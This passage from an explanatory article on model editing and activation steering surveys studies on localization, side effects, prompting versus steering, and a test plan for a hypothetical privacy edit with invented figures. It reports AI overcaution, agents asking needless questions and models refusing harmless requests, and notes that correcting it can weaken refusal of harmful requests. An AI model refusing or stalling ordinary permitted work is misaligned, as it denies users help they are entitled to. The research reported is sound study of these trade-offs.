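which is zero at s = 0.78. Now suppose another caller asks for the colleague's home address, and on this prompt A adds 1.0 and B subtracts 1.2. The unedited model leans towards withholding the address, at −0.2. With B scaled to 0.78, the difference is +0.06, and the model leans towards giving it out. A developer who wanted to loosen the rule about diagnoses has also loosened the rule about addresses.

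### Is the located site the best place to edit?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used facts to test the assumption that a behaviour should be edited where the search found it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing, the method used in the Space Needle experiment, to locate the layers that carried it.

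They then used an editing method called ROME, which makes a small change to one feed-forward matrix, to replace each fact with a false one. They repeated the edit at different layers and scored it as

rewrite score = (p(after) − p(before)) / (1 − p(before)),

where *p* is the probability of the new answer. Raising that probability from 0.01 to 0.99 gives a score of 0.99.

Tracing which layers carry a fact did little to predict where editing it would work best. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

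These percentages need care because edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The high scores are the most important result for anyone editing a model, because they mean an edit can succeed almost anywhere in the network. Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

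Their tentative explanation is that layers build up information gradually, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. An edit that works at a site is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour depends on that site. The researcher also has to show that the same edit works less well at other sites.

The study covered short English statements of fact in two older models, and later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with edit success across layers in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other.

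One reason for the mismatch is that patching and training have different limits. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) distinguishes what copying activations into a site can achieve from what training the weights there can achieve. Patching can work well at a site where training works badly. Fine-tuning can also move the mechanism as training proceeds. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) argues that choosing neurons before training can therefore misdirect it.

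### The same corrections in two places

The closest test for a conflict in behaviour comes from *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026), which studies agents that ask too many questions. If a user says "Ship the Sam draft now", the agent should act if only one draft is addressed to Sam, but ask which one if there are two. The paper pairs every clear request with an ambiguous one that has the same instruction but a different list of items.

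Five of 13 model families were suitable because, when given clear requests, they sometimes acted and sometimes asked a needless question. In each of the five, the researchers found a direction that affected this choice. Changing the activation along that direction at the last token of the prompt turned 72% to 100% of the needless questions into actions. Random directions almost never did, but the researchers tested them only at a milder setting. At that setting, the direction they had found worked in only 12% to 20% of cases in four families.

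They then trained two LoRA adapters on identical corrections, one in the layers around the located site and one in all layers. A simulated supervisor watched some of the edited agent's episodes and stepped in when it made a mistake. The supervisor's burden was

B = (W + 2I) / N,

where *N* is the number of episodes, *W* the number watched and *I* the number of interventions. The researchers fixed six criteria before training:

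1. Interventions fall by at least half.
2. The burden falls by at least half.
3. Justified questions, out of about 100 ambiguous requests, fall by no more than 10.
4. The score on a test of general ability falls by no more than 5 points.
5. The localised edit passes the first four criteria with at most a third of the trainable parameters of the all-layer edit. It must also either leave the burden no higher or do less damage to justified questions and general ability.
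6. The report gives the burden next to that of steering on the same requests, with no pass mark.

The table shows how many full runs passed the first four.

| Model | Located layers only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 (justified questions fell by 11 to 14) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 1 (the agent never asked) | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 (justified questions fell by 12 to 15) | 3 of 3 |
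| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 (justified questions fell by 51 to 92) | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Localised training did clearly better on one model and worse on three. The result on Phi-4 is closer than it looks, because this model asked fewer needless questions to begin with and most of its supervisor's burden came from watching. The burden therefore fell slowly even as total mistakes fell by 61% to 91%.

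The worst failures came from learning too simple a rule. In Gemma and Nemo, the localised edit taught the agent to stop asking questions, even when it should have asked. Zavattari and colleagues varied the number of layers they trained in Gemma. With three layers, the adapter could not learn the corrections, and with 8 to 12 it learned never to ask. It learned to act on clear requests and still question ambiguous ones only when they trained 18 of the model's 26 layers. In the Dana case, a narrow edit could similarly teach the model to hide every illness, including those that people are happy to discuss.

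Before training the later models, the researchers wrote down a rule for predicting which edit would work better, based on the angle between the located direction and a direction for the style of the reply. That rule failed on OLMo, and a revised rule based on the depth of the site failed on Phi-4. They did not fit a third, so for now anyone editing a model has to try both kinds of training.

The experiment used one-line requests with three items each, and a fixed rule supplied the corrections, so its results may not hold for realistic agents. But Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) found a similar gap between learning an action and learning when to use it. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, they taught Llama-3.1-8B rules that apply only in certain contexts, using LoRA adapters in either a quarter of the layers or all of them.

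| Layers trained | Learned the action | Withheld it when the rule did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 88% | 86% |
| Late | 93% | 64% |
| All | 94% | 90% |

In four other models, editing middle layers also worked better than editing late ones for withholding the action. Gemma's located site was late in the network, which could explain why the model stopped asking. But the localised edit passed every time in Qwen, whose site was almost as late, and failed badly in Nemo, whose site was near the middle.

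### Editing moral judgments

Most work on editing concerns facts, but in *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) built a test for edits to moral judgments. It contains about 1,200 edits drawn from four ethical theories. A typical edit makes the model say that cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". Ripa and Davies deliberately chose odd judgments, reasoning that a method able to produce them could also make the changes developers want.

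The comparison covers five methods on GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019. Two of them, SERAC and IKE, do not change the model's weights. SERAC sends relevant questions to a second model, and IKE puts examples of the new judgment in the prompt. In the first three columns of the table, 1 is a perfect score. In the last column, 0 means no change on related prompts.

| Method | Edited prompt | Action reworded | Verb reworded | Change on related prompts |
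|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.0005 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.0009 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.0004 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.0000 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.0027 |

ROME, the method that edits a specific place in the weights, succeeded on the original prompt but usually failed when the prompt described the action in different words. It ties the new judgment to the words for the action, so an edit to "cheating on an exam" may not affect "committing academic dishonesty". Ripa and Davies suggest that moral judgments may be spread more widely through the network than facts, which would give LoRA an advantage. However, they used ROME's default layer without searching for a better one, so the choice of layer could also explain the failures.

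The last column does not show that moral edits have no side effects. Ripa and Davies first used a standard locality measure, which gave every method a perfect score. They then switched to the absolute change in a word's probability on related prompts, and every method scored close to zero. This measure misses large relative changes to unlikely words. If an edit made "creativity" 20 times as likely to describe theft, raising its probability from 0.0001 to 0.002, the score would be only 0.0019. The measure also leaves out everything the model might write after that word. Ripa and Davies acknowledge that their test of locality is limited.

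### How common side effects are

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly for side effects and found many. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, they steered two Gemma-3 models and Qwen2.5-7B towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness or disclosing uncertainty. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a line through the scores at five steering strengths to measure how much the second behaviour changed as they steered towards the first.

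Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the usable range of strengths. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, so the effects came from the particular directions and not from disturbing the model in general.

Many of the side effects came from a single pattern, running from brief answers to elaborate ones, which explained about 64% of the variation. An edit meant to protect privacy could easily make answers shorter, which could then lower their scores for helpfulness or thoroughness.

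The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. Cosine similarity cannot predict this asymmetry because it is the same whichever direction comes first. Measures of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation. A small cosine similarity with the refusal direction also did not indicate that steering would leave refusals unchanged.

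Ong and colleagues therefore tried to forecast side effects by following the steering direction through the network. Their forecast for the effect of steering behaviour *i* on behaviour *j* is

r(j) · W v(i).

Here v(i) is the steering direction for the first behaviour, *W* is a matrix that predicts how activations change over the next few layers, and r(j) is a probe for the second behaviour. Both *W* and the probes were fitted on ordinary answers, without steering. The forecast for steering the second behaviour and measuring the first is r(i) · W v(j), which can have a different sign.

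Among the 10% of pairs with the largest forecasts, the forecast sign was right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Forecasts of the whole pattern were weaker, with an average rank correlation with the measured effects of 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.79 to 0.91 for repeating the measurement. The size of an effect depended mostly on which behaviour was affected, and a simple average for that behaviour predicted the largest effects better than the forecast did.

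Even among the strongest forecasts, roughly a quarter to a third have the wrong sign. Forecasts can help a researcher decide what to test first, but a behaviour still needs a test even when its forecast is reassuring. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) describes another approach, which limits the damage in advance by seeking the least disruptive change that still aligns the activations with the intended direction by a set amount.

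### Comparing edits with a plain prompt

An edit also has to work better than prompting the model. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, measuring how clearly each method brought out a concept and how it affected fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, refusals and other outcomes. No activation steering method produced a stronger effect than the study's main prompt without causing larger side effects overall.

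The table gives some of their results for Gemma-2-2B. Each entry is the change from the unedited model in a score that runs from 0 to 2. "Average difference" is the usual steering direction, and A-PSR is a trained steering method that varies its strength from token to token. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in the concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English |
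|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Average difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

Some methods brought out the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but their answers were less relevant to the user's request. In the other languages, the gain in the concept mostly persisted, but relevance fell more than in English for 11 of the 13 methods compared. A developer who tests an edit only in English may therefore think it is safer than it is.

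The overall comparison gives equal weight to every kind of side effect, so a developer who cared mainly about refusals might rank the methods differently. The concepts came from a list of sparse autoencoder features, and few resemble values.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found similar side effects in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering brought out personality traits slightly better than prompting did, scoring 90.8 out of 100 against 87.9. But across all 50 behaviours, the answers' relevance averaged 44 with steering and about 80 with prompting, and their coherence averaged 49 with steering and 88 with prompting. The steering averages seem to include very strong settings, so they probably exaggerate the side effects of steering at a sensible strength.

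Prompting does not always work better than steering. When Zavattari and colleagues told Qwen2.5-3B not to ask unnecessary questions, the supervisor had to step in slightly more often. They got better results by steering the model only when one probe indicated that the request was clear and another indicated that the model was about to ask a question anyway. Over three runs of 200 episodes each, total mistakes fell from 86–95 per run to 16–24. But the agent also acted on a few more ambiguous requests without asking, which could be a worse mistake than a needless question.

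Zavattari and colleagues also found a failure they could fix without editing the model. In about half of episodes, agents asked a question, received the answer and asked again. The software around the model had left the agent's own question out of the conversation. Once the researchers put it back, the problem disappeared in both models they tested. They recommend checking the surrounding software first, then trying a prompt, then steering, and editing the weights only if these fail.

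### What steering results say about weight edits

Most of the evidence on side effects comes from steering, but a developer may want a permanent edit. How well the results carry over depends on the edit. Results from scaling a head carry over exactly, because multiplying its output weights by 0.78 has the same effect as multiplying its output by 0.78 during a run. Results from adding a fixed vector at every token also carry over exactly if the developer stores that vector as a constant in the layer.

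Other edits only resemble steering. Suppose a developer adds a simple "rank-one" matrix to the weights *W* of a component. For an input *x*, with vectors *v* and *k* and a strength *c*, the output becomes

(W + c v kᵀ)x = Wx + c(k · x)v.

A rank-one weight edit steers along a direction *v*, with a strength that depends on how closely the input matches another direction *k*. Side effects measured while steering at a constant strength may therefore appear on different prompts after the edit, or not at all. *Steer2Edit* (2026) uses edits of this form to turn steering vectors into changes to individual model components.

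Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, show that steering and fine-tuning are nearly equivalent when the changes are small and the steering is applied in the right place. They also show where the two differ. A layer's feed-forward part takes the stream *x* and returns x + W F(x), where *F* stands for the activity of its neurons. Fine-tuning *W* changes only the second term, whereas steering after the layer changes the whole sum, including what was already in the stream.

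In one set of tests, trained steering came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. The two methods can therefore have similar intended effects, but their side effects could still differ.

Some direct evidence shows that weight edits can have side effects. In the Gemma-2-2B results above, answers were less relevant after LoRA or full fine-tuning than with the prompt. When Zavattari and colleagues trained all layers of Qwen to stop asking needless questions, the agent began to repeat questions the user had already answered, which the original model rarely or never did. It seems reasonable to expect side effects from weight edits about as readily as from steering, and to measure them separately for each edit.

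The behaviour of permanently edited models also needs testing after later training. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models with steering built into their weights. After routine fine-tuning, the weight changes remained even in runs where the behaviour had returned to what it was before steering, so checking that the edited weights are intact is not enough.

### Correcting needless refusals

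Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" This is interference, because a good answer would be both helpful and harmless. In *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this interference in attention heads.

One method compared harmless and harmful requests that had the same form but different nouns, to find attention heads that attended more strongly to the noun in the harmless version. It scaled these heads down when the first token of an answer leaned towards refusal. It also combined the edited model's predictions with those of the original model under a strict safety prompt, so that the model would still refuse harmful requests.

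Each cell shows the result before and after the correction. OR-Bench and the harmless part of XSTest contain requests that sound harmful but aren't. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks.

| Model | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, OR-Bench | Harmful requests handled safely | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73% → 83% | 72% → 87% | 72% → 77% | 60% → 58% |
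| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 92% | 34% → 87% | 95% → 92% | 65% → 63% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79% → 99% | 59% → 86% | 93% → 90% | 65% → 62% |

Needless refusals fell sharply in all three models, but safety fell by three points in the two larger ones. Unsafe answers rose from 5% to 8% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 7% to 10% in Llama, so the edited models gave roughly one and a half times as many as the originals.

A control on Llama shows why an edit's effects on harmless and harmful requests need to be measured together. When Wang and colleagues instead scaled down the heads with the lowest scores, the model still answered 95% of XSTest's harmless requests. But it safely handled only 48.5% of the harmful ones, compared with 84% when they scaled the heads they had located.

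The heads' contribution to the improvement is less clear. Without the step that combines the two sets of predictions, the model answered 70% of harmless requests on another benchmark, OKTest, instead of 96%. That is below the 85% reported for the uncorrected model, but the two figures may not be comparable because the full method's score on a general knowledge test differs between the two experiments (50% and 60%). Removing the safety prompt lowered the share of harmful requests that Llama handled safely from 90% to 82%.

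Wang and colleagues also gave the same safety prompt to SCANS, an existing steering method. SCANS then answered 92% of the harmless XSTest requests and handled 93% of harmful requests safely, while Wang and colleagues' method scored 99% and 90%. Part of their method's advantage on harmless requests may therefore come from accepting slightly less safety on harmful ones. To isolate the role of the heads, one could run the full method with no heads scaled, then with random heads from the same layers scaled.

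Too strong an intervention weakens refusals of harmful requests. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found that every correction it tested on four Llama models made them answer more harmless requests but also more unsafe ones. A method that reduced attention to certain words increased unsafe answers the most.

Edits in the opposite direction need the same pair of tests. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) scales up heads that detect harm or support refusal, and tests both safety and general knowledge. A model that refused every sensitive request could do well on both tests, so a developer would also have to count needless refusals.

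### A test plan for the Dana edit

Suppose a developer decides that privacy should take priority when Dana has asked for it, and has prepared an edit to the located heads. These are the tests to run before keeping the edit.

| Test | For the Dana edit | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Both values | Does the model protect Dana when she wants privacy, and tell the truth when colleagues can know? | The gain in privacy is too small, or honesty falls by more than the limit |
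| Nearby values | Fairness, refusal of harmful requests, needless refusals | Any of them falls by more than its limit |
| General ability | Knowledge, mathematics, following instructions, fluency | The loss exceeds its limit |
| New wordings | Other requests, open answers, other languages | The gain disappears or the side effects grow |
| Random-site edit | The same change to random heads in the same layers | It works about as well |
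| Plain prompt | An instruction that states the priority | It works as well with fewer side effects |

The developer should set the limits before seeing any results, as Zavattari and colleagues did.

The random-site comparison can use a measure from *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026). It scores how much of an edit's effect falls on the intended features, from near 0 to 1, and divides this by the score for an edit to random components. If the located edit scores 0.6 and the random one 0.2, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means the located site did no better than a random one. The random edit should be about as large as the real one, because a bigger change usually does more damage.

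The tests need enough prompts to detect a harmful change. For example, an edit to Qwen2.5-7B raised its rate of unsafe answers from 5% to 8%. A test with 200 harmful requests before the edit and a different 200 after it could easily miss that change, because the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 5 percentage points. About 1,050 requests each time would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Using the same requests before and after usually reduces the number needed.

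The results might look like this, with invented numbers. The developer wants privacy to improve by at least 20 points and will accept a loss of at most 5 points on any other row.

| Measure | Unedited | Plain prompt | Random-site edit | Located edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the illness private when Dana wants that | 40% | 71% | 43% | 84% |
| Tells the truth when colleagues can know | 96% | 94% | 93% | 71% |
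| Refuses harmful requests | 95% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Answers harmless questions about health | 92% | 91% | 90% | 85% |
| General knowledge | 68% | 68% | 67% | 67% |

The developer should drop the located edit, even though it protects Dana most often and clearly beats the random one. With the located edit, the model also hides the illness when Dana is happy for colleagues to know, and it answers fewer harmless questions about health. Both losses exceed the limit, but a developer who looked only at the first row would miss them and keep the edit. Like the agents that stopped asking questions altogether, the edited model has learned an action but not when to avoid it. The prompt meets every requirement and is easy to undo.
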